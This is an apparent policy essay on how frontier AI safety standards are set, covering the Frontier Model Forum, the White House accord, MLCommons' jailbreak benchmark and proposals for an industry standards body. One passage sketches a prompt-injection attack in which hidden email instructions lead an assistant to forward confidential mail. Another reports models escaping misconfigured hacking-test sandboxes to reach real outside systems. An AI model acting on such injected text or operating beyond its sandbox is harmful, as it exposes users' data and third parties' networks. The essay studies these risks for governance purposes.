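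The consortium also depended on the government of the day. Its work supported an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness. In June the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, leaving it without a permanent head, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is much less clear what became of the consortium's working groups. FMF, which has far fewer members, at least kept its work on biology, cyber and security going through the change of president.

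In September 2026 the White House convened a smaller group. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The six companies, four of which already belong to FMF, also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which is very close to FMF's mandate.

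The accord does not specify what an auditor must test or who may act as one, and it has no penalties. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking a public promise. This might work against a company that hired no auditor, but would be much harder to use against one that hired a lenient auditor. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those standards will show whether the meetings can produce anything as specific as the EU's clause on outside evaluators.

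Convenors who want everyone to sign sometimes settle for much weaker commitments. The day after that meeting, King Charles III launched a set of AI principles at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia present. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Probably no company would refuse to endorse that principle, and it is hard to think of a test that would show a company had violated it. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

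### MLCommons and the 39 models

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium of companies and researchers, best known for measuring how fast computers train and run AI models. It also runs AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks. MLCommons says it aims for measures that are "broad-based, consensus-driven and thus industry-standard", and it invites people to join the working group that develops its jailbreak benchmark. The group meets twice on Thursdays, once at a time that suits Europe and the United States and once late enough to suit Singapore.

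A small company can therefore influence the test without being a frontier developer or paying FMF's fees, though it still has to spare somebody who understands the subject. The consortium has to turn the discussion into prompts, rules for marking answers and a score. The program that marks the answers needs a definite rule, so people who disagree about what counts as a harmful answer can't avoid the disagreement by using a vague phrase such as "rigorous testing".

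The jailbreak benchmark measures how safely a model responds to ordinary prompts and to attacks. The attacks use either text alone or text with an image. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the resilience gap. It tested 39 models, and none did as well under attack as its ordinary safety rating would suggest.

This finding is useful to anyone who buys a model based on its ordinary rating, since that rating will overstate how well the model resists misuse. But it is unsurprising, because MLCommons follows a definition from a forthcoming international standard under which nobody can completely prevent jailbreaks. The size of each gap matters more than the fact that all the models had one, since a gap of one point and a gap of 40 points would both count among the 39.

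Even the size can mislead if people read it alone. Imagine two models:

| | Safe answers to ordinary prompts | Safe answers under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 78% | 20 points |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

Model B has the smaller gap, but it gives harmful answers to 30 per cent of attacks, compared with 22 per cent for Model A. A developer could also narrow its gap by making the model worse at ordinary prompts, so readers need all three figures.

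MLCommons plans to improve the automatic marking and to bring the image test up to the standard of the text test, so its present scores are probably best used for rough comparisons between models. Refining the tests will not change the fact that a group anyone may join is a poor place to discuss exactly where would-be makers of biological weapons fail. Open consortia suit work that is safe to share, such as how to mark an answer, how to report uncertainty and how to compare a model with and without an attack.

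Developers have no duty to use AILuminate or to act on a bad result. A customer or regulator could impose one, for instance by requiring a minimum score in a contract. They could not use FMF's list of safeguards this way, because nothing in it can be scored.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more power over companies on 14 July 2026. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to establish a standards body for frontier AI. It would be a self-regulatory organisation on the pattern of FINRA, with federal oversight and with most of its money from the industry. (Hassabis has since given up running Google's AI work and become Google DeepMind's chair.)

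Any developer whose model scored above a certain level on benchmarks chosen by the body would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it published its weights. It would not apply to join, as companies do with FMF. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass it before release in the American market.

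Hassabis proposes that the companies help design the first tests, and he expects the body to write its own secret tests later so that developers can't tune their models to the questions. It would update the tests perhaps every three months. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. This would be legally easier under a government supervisor than under a private agreement.

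The 30 days would limit what the body could learn. A bottleneck assessment would fit, but a study like the eight-week trial with novices would not, so the body would have to judge new models by benchmarks and red-teaming. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a company could share its model two days before release and still meet the terms of the voluntary stage.

Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the voluntary stage has worked. If the companies' representatives could delay that decision, the voluntary stage might last as long as it suited them. The make-up of the board is therefore important. In the essay, Hassabis promises a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), where he envisaged a board with an independent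 majority.

Other executives welcomed the idea. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters, and Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* adds Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. They praised the general direction, but the leading companies had different plans in mind. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, to decide whether a model was safe enough, with the power to block releases from its first day. Under Hassabis's plan, that decision would begin with a body financed by the companies. Altman wanted an international forum led by the United States, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply.

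Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea in a phone call, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. Meta had also been the only FMF member to refuse the EU's Code. Unless the law required Meta to take part, a standards body could lack one of the largest developers.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported the three companies' talks on 13 September 2026. CNN's sources, quoted by Scripps News, said that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks and that the talks would continue with or without the Trump administration. OpenAI confirmed two days later that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, The Straits Times reported.

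Hassabis had wanted federal oversight, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was considering a similar body that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. But according to Stan, a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. Their working group had tentatively chosen the name Standards Authority for Frontier AI and was considering well-known people to run it.

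The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have announced a launch, although an aggregator site has claimed that it launched.

Nothing public explains how the new body would relate to FMF, which already works on evaluations and incident reporting. FMF's experts might go on drafting advice, with the Authority turning some of it into rules. FMF's vague wording would then become a practical problem, because an auditor can't certify that a company has measured "significant" uplift until someone defines the term.

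### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA's power comes mostly from American law, which requires nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to be a member. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally has to stop doing that business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect. It also hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and a firm that loses there can go to court.

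A private Authority could expel a developer too, but the developer could keep selling its models. Suppose waiting another month to fix a safety problem would cost a company $400 million in sales. If the Authority threatened a $500 million fine, the company could resign, release the model and avoid the fine. It would lose some reputation and perhaps some cautious customers, but the Authority could not impose any further loss. A contract might bind members to pay fines even after they left, though the companies would first have to agree to it.

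FINRA also oversees far more firms, over 3,000, so it can punish one without endangering its budget. If three AI companies funded the Authority equally, the departure of any one would cut its income by a third, and its staff would know this when writing an unfavourable report.

Even with these advantages, FINRA is not fully independent. Its public governors must outnumber its industry ones, but *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes concerns about "composition drift", in which public members acquire interests that pull them towards the industry. Suppose a board has seven public members and six from companies. If one public member votes with the companies in the hope of getting a job at an AI developer, the companies can win seven to six, even though public members formally hold the majority.

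The American nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can work without formal powers of this kind. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The operators had learned that one operator's failure could ruin them all, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and improve one another's plants. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends that AI companies follow this precedent.

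But the operators already had a government regulator that could shut a plant down, and the institute's ratings came to affect what they paid for insurance. Live Science also concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms, and that model weights are easier to hide than a power station. Nuclear inspectors know which reactors exist, but the Authority's inspectors might not know about a model that a company was using only internally.

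Certifying auditors may be the Authority's most promising source of leverage. Under the White House accord, six companies have agreed to hire an outside auditor, but the accord doesn't define who is qualified. If customers and insurers came to expect an auditor certified by the Authority, a company that left the Authority would still have to meet its standards. This would give the Authority some influence over companies it can't punish. The companies would also have set the terms for licensing their own auditors.

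### Should companies write the rules?

Supporters of industry drafting usually argue first that it is faster, since models change every few months and a statute can take years. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued along these lines in Europe, telling officials that rapidly evolving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a race to the bottom. The Cato Institute similarly praises the White House accord for letting companies choose their own auditors without waiting for a government licensing scheme.

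The record on speed favours industry less than one might expect. The EU's chairs took just over nine months to produce the whole Code, with 1,000 people commenting, while FMF took seven months to go from its question about disclosure to a preliminary answer for biology alone. The EU missed its deadline, and FMF had none. Companies can certainly move faster than a legislature, but a public process with paid drafters and a legal deadline need not be slow.

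The argument from developers' knowledge is better. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people at the frontier of AI, and few legislators would claim to know more than them about evaluations or jailbreaks. Yet he also said that the companies had no consensus on what the standards should be. Developers can contribute their expertise without controlling the process, as they did in the EU, where the chairs consulted them closely and then wrote the text themselves.

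Critics worry most about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery. Experts who come from the companies, expect to return to them and depend on them for access may sincerely come to see whatever suits the companies as reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues compare the arrangement with credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

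*Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion column, argues that AI companies welcome regulation only if they have designed it, and quotes Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits. Altman may be right that the benefits justify some harm, but the people who would suffer it have at least as good a claim to decide as the company that would collect the revenue, and they have no vote in an industry body.

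CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that US senator Bernie Sanders concluded that the world needs binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. Such rules would deal with capture by the companies, but government control carries the risk that an election can change a public body's purpose, as the fate of NIST's consortium showed.

Smaller firms have a separate complaint, that a complex certification process favours the largest developers. Axios points out that those developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through it. Hassabis partly answers this by exempting models below the frontier. But a start-up would lose the exemption once its model was good enough to compete with the leaders', and would then face the same process with far fewer staff.

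Hassabis expects companies to work with the standards body on serious weaknesses found after release, which would be harder for developers of open models. They can issue a corrected version, but they can't recall copies people have already downloaded. If no open-source developers help draft the rules, the body might easily write one that only closed models could satisfy, and its members would have little commercial reason to notice.

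### Dividing the work

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the job into three parts, each with its own source of funding. People not paid by the industry would define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable. Independent institutions would then carry out the evaluations. For example, the think tank RAND could contribute experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology knowledge of civil rights.

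The companies would still contribute what they know, since their engineers would help build the shared tools. They would have less control over the definitions, where their interests conflict most with the public's. A company might gain a great deal from helping decide what score counts as dangerous, but it gains no obvious advantage from helping pay for a better way to run a test.

Under the proposal, each developer would also sign a single multi-year agreement to fund the work and open its models to evaluators, including models it uses only internally. At present, a company usually grants access one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, so an evaluator who publishes bad results may not be given access again. With a longer agreement, the company could not quietly withdraw the money or the access after a poor result.

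Nguyen and colleagues propose that evaluators report at three levels: ratings for the public, detailed findings for the company, and classified details for the government. This resembles FMF's reporting tiers, except that outsiders write the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the beginning, because officials in Brussels or Tokyo are unlikely to accept an American industry body's certificate on trust.

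They do not identify a source for the non-industry money, but writing the definitions need not cost much. FMF produced its briefs on thresholds, safeguards and disclosure with operating revenue of $3 million in 2025. A foundation or a few governments could pay for an independent group of the same size. Testing would cost far more, but the companies could fund it without also writing the standards.

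## Whether companies act on what the groups agree

A working group has influenced a company only if the company did something it would not otherwise have done. A company can help write a brief and praise it in public, then carry on as before. It can also follow a brief perfectly because FMF based it on what the company was already doing. Nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done, but the timing and specificity of a change, and what the company gave up to make it, give some idea.

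The evidence that a group's text influenced companies is stronger if a practice appeared in their policies after the text did, if the advice is specific enough that a company could break it, and if any company gave up money, time or customers to follow it. Without specific advice, nobody can tell whether a company is following it. Timing is the weakest evidence, because the text and the policies can share a cause, and because a group may change minds in its meetings long before it publishes anything. Sacrifice is the most convincing, since companies rarely give up much for advice they do not take seriously.

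### Before and after each text

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, when the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) was two months old and had no director. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, wrote about such policies that month. The FMF cited both when it introduced its own reports on frameworks in April 2025.

When the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) published *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* on 8 November 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had frameworks. The five components are identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, adding safeguards, and governing the process inside the company. FMF drew them from the Seoul commitments, its members' published frameworks and expert advice. FMF's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published on 7 February 2025, describes outcome-based thresholds and cites Meta, which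 had published its approach four days earlier.

The table sets these two briefs and two later texts beside what the members did.

| FMF text | What members had already done | What members did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Components of a framework (8 November 2024) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published frameworks | Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs by 22 April 2025 |
| Kinds of threshold (7 February 2025) | Most frameworks used capability thresholds, and Meta had just chosen outcome-based ones | Capability thresholds were still the commonest kind for biology in May 2025 |
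| Biosafety thresholds (12 May 2025) | All six had published variations on one threshold | Google added a baseline for measuring uplift, and Anthropic removed its 2023 baseline |
| Risk taxonomy and thresholds (18 June 2025) | All six had frameworks with thresholds | Google sharpened its definitions in September 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 |

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) seems most likely to have influenced the new frameworks from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, because all three companies were members and published after its brief on components. But they also faced a deadline they had accepted in Seoul. In April 2025 the FMF counted 12 developers with frameworks, six of which (Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI) were not members. It still found the same five elements typical of frameworks in general.

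The outsiders could have read FMF's brief, so this comparison does not rule out influence, but the Seoul commitments are a simpler explanation. FMF's footnotes match each component to one or more of the numbered commitments, with safeguards under the third to fifth and governance under the sixth to eighth. A company that drafted from the Seoul text alone would probably have used much the same headings. It could also have consulted METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of existing policies that FMF cites and that appeared ten weeks before FMF's brief.

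Google's new baseline is a better candidate for the influence of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). In a May 2025 brief, FMF wrote that measuring a model's marginal risk requires a baseline. Google's biology threshold did not have one then, but its current framework does. Anthropic, however, dropped its baseline after the same brief, so the evidence for FMF's influence is mixed.

The Frontier Model Forum suggested in the biology brief that its members could agree on what "significant" uplift means. Nine months later, it repeated the suggestion in nearly the same words in its report on cyber risks. If the members had settled the question for biology in the meantime, the forum would presumably have mentioned it.

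### Did the biology brief record a convergence or cause one?

The biology brief cannot have caused the agreement it describes, because all six companies had already published the thresholds that FMF summarised in it. The meetings behind the brief might have caused it, since FMF's biology group was at work by August 2024, before Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks. Specialists at those three companies may have settled on the same threshold while talking to their rivals.

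There are at least four other explanations. The Seoul commitments required thresholds of some kind, but not a focus on amateurs with biological weapons. That focus was already in the research literature, and the Frontier Model Forum itself points to similar discussions in papers from 2023 and 2024, the earliest by the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink. The companies could also copy one another, since three frameworks were public when the other three companies began writing theirs. People also carry ideas between employers. For example, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic.

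Companies that copied one another and read the same literature could have written six similar thresholds without any meetings. The meetings may still have helped, perhaps by reassuring a drafter at one company that specialists elsewhere had reached the same view. FMF compared only its own members, so one test would be to compare the biology thresholds of the six outsiders. If Cohere and NAVER also wrote about amateurs, membership probably made little difference. Quite different thresholds would suggest that the meetings mattered.

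The companies could resolve much of this uncertainty themselves by releasing dated drafts. Drafts from before and after a meeting would show whether the wording changed, but not whether the discussion caused the change.

Recording an agreement has some value even if FMF did not bring the agreement about. FMF printed the six thresholds side by side in May 2025, so anyone can see how the companies have changed them since. Without such a table, a company can change its policy gradually and few outsiders will notice.

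### What companies did when a model came close

Frameworks do sometimes impose burdens on companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers could adapt, notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached a biological threshold, and had added safeguards. All three developers belong to FMF and had acted by mid-August 2025.

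Filters cost money to run and turn away some honest customers, so these decisions are evidence that the companies' own frameworks affected their conduct. They are much weaker evidence that FMF influenced them, because each company applied a threshold it had adopted before FMF's biology brief appeared. The most important part of these decisions was adding safeguards without proof that the models were dangerous, and the brief contained no rule for uncertain results.

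Three rivals made the same precautionary choice within a few months, which may be a sign of informal influence. A safety team that has heard how another company reasoned about an uncertain result will find it easier to make the same case to its own managers. But Anthropic announced its decision in May, so the others could have learned of it from the news.

### How outsiders grade the companies

The March 2025 brief on reporting tiers should have made companies' accounts of their biological tests more alike. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) offers an early check. It compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, and notes what each developer included and left out. The three reports were among the most detailed published that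 spring.

Each of the three reports contained useful details that the other two lacked. If one company could safely publish a detail, the other two probably could have too, unless their tests were much more sensitive. The companies had had only weeks or a few months to absorb FMF's brief, so the result is better evidence of where they started than of whether the guidance failed. Repeating the comparison with reports from 2026 would be a fairer test, especially if the researchers also scored those reports against FMF's public tier.

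The Future of Life Institute's index grades whole companies rather than single reports. Each grade combines many subjects, including some that FMF has never written about, so it cannot show whether a company followed a particular FMF brief.

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that there was growing agreement on the broad structure of frameworks but "still significant variation" in how companies implemented them. It gave this variation as a reason for its series of technical reports. Outsiders could test whether the reports reduced the variation by measuring it before and after publication, but so far there are only scattered comparisons by different people using different standards.

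### Advice that a company could break

The most specific advice from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is about security. Its *Foundational Security Practices*, from July 2024, recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on critical tasks, that staff log in with methods that resist phishing, and that companies encrypt their models with strong standards, of which it names one. A company could break these recommendations without outsiders knowing, because only the company can see details such as who approved an administrative task. FMF added that the recommendations might not apply to all firms in all situations.

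The Frontier Model Forum's report on outside testing, *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), is much harder for companies to violate. It sorts the work of outside assessors into three functions. Assessors can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking its reasoning. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to get past its safeguards. They can also provide expertise that the developer's staff lack.

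Repeating a test can expose a mistake in how the developer ran it, but cannot show that the developer chose the wrong test. A review of methods can catch the wrong choice of test but may miss a bug in the software. A company that wants to reassure the public therefore needs to say which kind of outside work it commissioned, and it can use FMF's terms to do so.

FMF wrote that confirming the developer's results may be enough for a model far from a threshold, while a model near or past one might also benefit from tests by other methods. This guidance doesn't oblige a company to do anything, and a member could hire no outside assessors without contradicting the report. FMF described the practices as ones that various members had "used or considered", so the report may include some that a company discussed and rejected.

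METR's template shows that more specific wording is possible. One of its cyber thresholds applies when a model has an even chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours. For models with the most dangerous chemical and biological abilities, METR suggests that experts should spend thousands of hours trying and failing to find a universal jailbreak before release. Testers could check either requirement and report that a company had missed it. Specific wording can still leave companies some flexibility, since METR says developers are free to choose other requirements and warns that its own suggestions may not be sufficient.

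The template is also a rival to FMF as an influence on developers. METR based it mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on its own comparison of company policies, so a developer that copied it would take ideas more directly from the Code's independent chairs and METR than from FMF.

Citations in laws and in companies' reports on new models would be another sign of influence, though a weak one, since an official can cite a brief without changing anything. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) itself often cites its members, and 11 of the 30 footnotes in its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) refer to material that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI published under its own name. FMF has also sent US agencies at least five formal comments since September 2024, which show that it tries to shape official guidance but not that it succeeds.

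### Anthropic and the promise to pause

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) brief on components includes one commitment specific enough that a company could clearly break it. If a model passes a threshold before its developer has effective safeguards, the developer commits to appropriate action, such as restricting further development and release. FMF reported that this commitment was "present in all existing safety frameworks" and called it a key requirement of the Seoul commitments. In the brief's summary table, FMF words the commitment more firmly, asking companies to promise a pause if the remaining risk is too high.

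In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change took effect 11 days after the Frontier Model Forum's cyber report, which still described thresholds as a way to decide when companies should restrict development or deployment.

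Anthropic did not break a rule, because FMF's brief is not binding. It could even argue that it still complies, since "appropriate action" need not mean a pause, and FMF had said in the same brief that companies should set out how they would update their frameworks. Anthropic was open about its change and said the reason was the danger that a careful developer would stop while careless ones carried on. A company that no longer expects to keep a promise does the public some service by withdrawing it before it would apply.

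Still, the episode is strong evidence that FMF's agreement did little to constrain its members. The pledge required almost nothing of companies while their models were far from the thresholds, and FMF could accurately say that every framework contained it. As models improved, keeping the pledge began to look burdensome. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such promises. By that account, FMF's statement no longer holds for four of its six members.

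Anthropic's policy has also moved away from the brief in which risks it covers. FMF wrote that frameworks should identify and analyse chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but Anthropic's main policy no longer has thresholds for radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

FMF could hardly have forced Anthropic to keep its pledge. Anthropic's own argument suggests that a joint promise might have lasted longer than six separate ones, but competition law makes such a promise risky. FMF could still have recorded the change at no legal risk. Its list of publications on 10 September 2026 showed the components brief with its original date and no newer version. A short annual table of which members still promise to pause, and on what conditions, would at least stop readers from relying on a consensus that has lapsed.

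### When tests reached real systems

Several developers' models reached outside organisations' systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such cases that summer, and Anthropic's involved misconfigured tests. The same contractor, Irregular, ran some of the tests.

Testing a model's ability to hack is itself dangerous. The testers tell the model to attack something, often before the developer has added safeguards, and rely on barriers around the test to keep the attack on practice targets. If the barriers have a gap, a model following its instructions may attack a real company without anyone intending it.

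The Frontier Model Forum had already addressed several parts of this problem in July 2024, when it advised companies to divide their networks into separate zones, give people and software as little access as possible, and set clear rules for outsiders who test models. These measures might have helped, but the Forum's main concern was preventing theft of the model rather than harm by the model to third parties.

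The report on outside assessors has a section on what the Frontier Model Forum calls "security readiness", which covers confidentiality, data handling and control over who can see sensitive material. In August 2025, about eight months before the earliest of Anthropic's cases, the Forum listed secure environments for testing dangerous abilities among the areas that needed further work.

By February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum seems to have taken containment for granted. Its account of hacking exercises described an isolated and strictly controlled environment as one of their features. Such exercises should be run that way, but the description does not help anyone check whether their own test environment is isolated.

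The next month, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) came closer to the problem in *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), a letter to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The letter names four main concerns about AI agents: leaks of sensitive data, tampering with a model, "rogue action" and "unsafe configuration". Rogue action covers unintended or harmful behaviour by an agent, and unsafe configuration covers weaknesses in how people set an agent up, such as letting it operate beyond its intended boundaries. These last two concerns describe the later incidents rather well. But FMF was writing about agents at work for customers, and it gave most attention to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

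The Frontier Model Forum's brief on agent security came out on 3 June, after some of the incidents had happened but before the companies disclosed them. It recommended running agents in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and limiting the network connections they can make. It stressed that some of these limits should lie outside the agent's reasoning, so that nothing the agent reads or concludes can lift them. Hacking tests need this kind of control. But the Forum addressed the brief to businesses that deploy agents, and covered only agents deployed for a benign purpose.

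Testers presumably already knew to use a sandbox, but they lacked advice on how to discover that it had a hole in it. A specific rule might require someone other than the test's designer to try to reach the outside world from the test machine before the model starts, and require the test to stop automatically at the first unexpected connection. An investigator could later establish whether a company or contractor had broken such a rule.

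A shared contractor strengthens the case for agreeing on the rule jointly. Suppose six companies each run their own tests, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of a serious gap in its barriers. If the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one company has a gap in a given year is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶). If all six use one contractor with the same 5 per cent chance of leaving a gap, that chance falls to 5 per cent, but any gap affects all six. Companies that hire the contractor separately may each assume that another client has checked the contractor's work.

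The companies suspended some of their work after the incidents. Anthropic wrote in a post of 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra*. These were responses to an emergency, and nothing about their timing suggests that FMF's guidance led to them.

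FMF itself was slower. Its list of briefs on 10 September showed only one published after the first disclosures, a 31 July brief on biological tools. FMF had spent seven months on its brief on reporting tiers, so a few weeks is not long by its standards, and it may have shared advice privately through its information-sharing channel. Still, public advice would have reached contractors and developers outside FMF, who run similar tests and cannot use the channel.

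### Habits and shared vocabulary

Defenders of voluntary guidance can reply that it works mainly through the people who take part. For example, a biologist at one company might meet with her counterparts for two years, learn that a model's refusal to answer doesn't prove it is unable to, and design better tests as a result. Her company's policy would not change, no press release would mention FMF, and the better tests might even save money. Judging the guidance by published policies and visible costs would miss this effect.

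This is a plausible account of how professions learn. The brief on agents contains a good example of a habit that could spread. If an assistant can read a user's private email, open messages from strangers and send replies, a stranger can hide an instruction in a message telling it to forward confidential mail. The attack needs all three abilities, so a designer can prevent it by removing any one of them. Meta published a rule along these lines in October 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum included it among the possible defences seven months later. An engineer at Amazon might now apply the rule without remembering where she heard it, and she could equally have learned it from Meta's original post as from the Forum.

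FMF's people also take part in other groups. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Meserole on its steering committee with Yoshua Bengio, who led a group on the EU's Code, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Contributors took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. The industry and its critics can exchange ideas through such overlaps, but committee membership does not show who persuaded whom.

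The reply would be more convincing if its supporters said what would count against it. FMF has used the term "bottleneck assessment" since April 2025, so a researcher could use companies' public reports on new models to compare members with non-members before and after that date. The shared vocabulary would have changed members' work if they adopted the term and also began to explain which obstacle they had tested, but not if they reported the same tests as before under the new name.

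As a second check, an outside researcher could give safety teams at several companies the same ambiguous test result once a year and ask what they would do next. If FMF members' answers became more alike and more careful than those of other developers, the meetings would be a reasonable explanation.

The summer's failures to contain tests count against this account more heavily than the loss of Anthropic's pledge to pause. Habits among safety staff were unlikely to save the pledge, because a company's leaders decide whether to keep it, and their decision depends on what competitors do. Containing a test is a technical habit, and no company gains commercially when its model breaks into a stranger's network, so informal influence should be strongest there.
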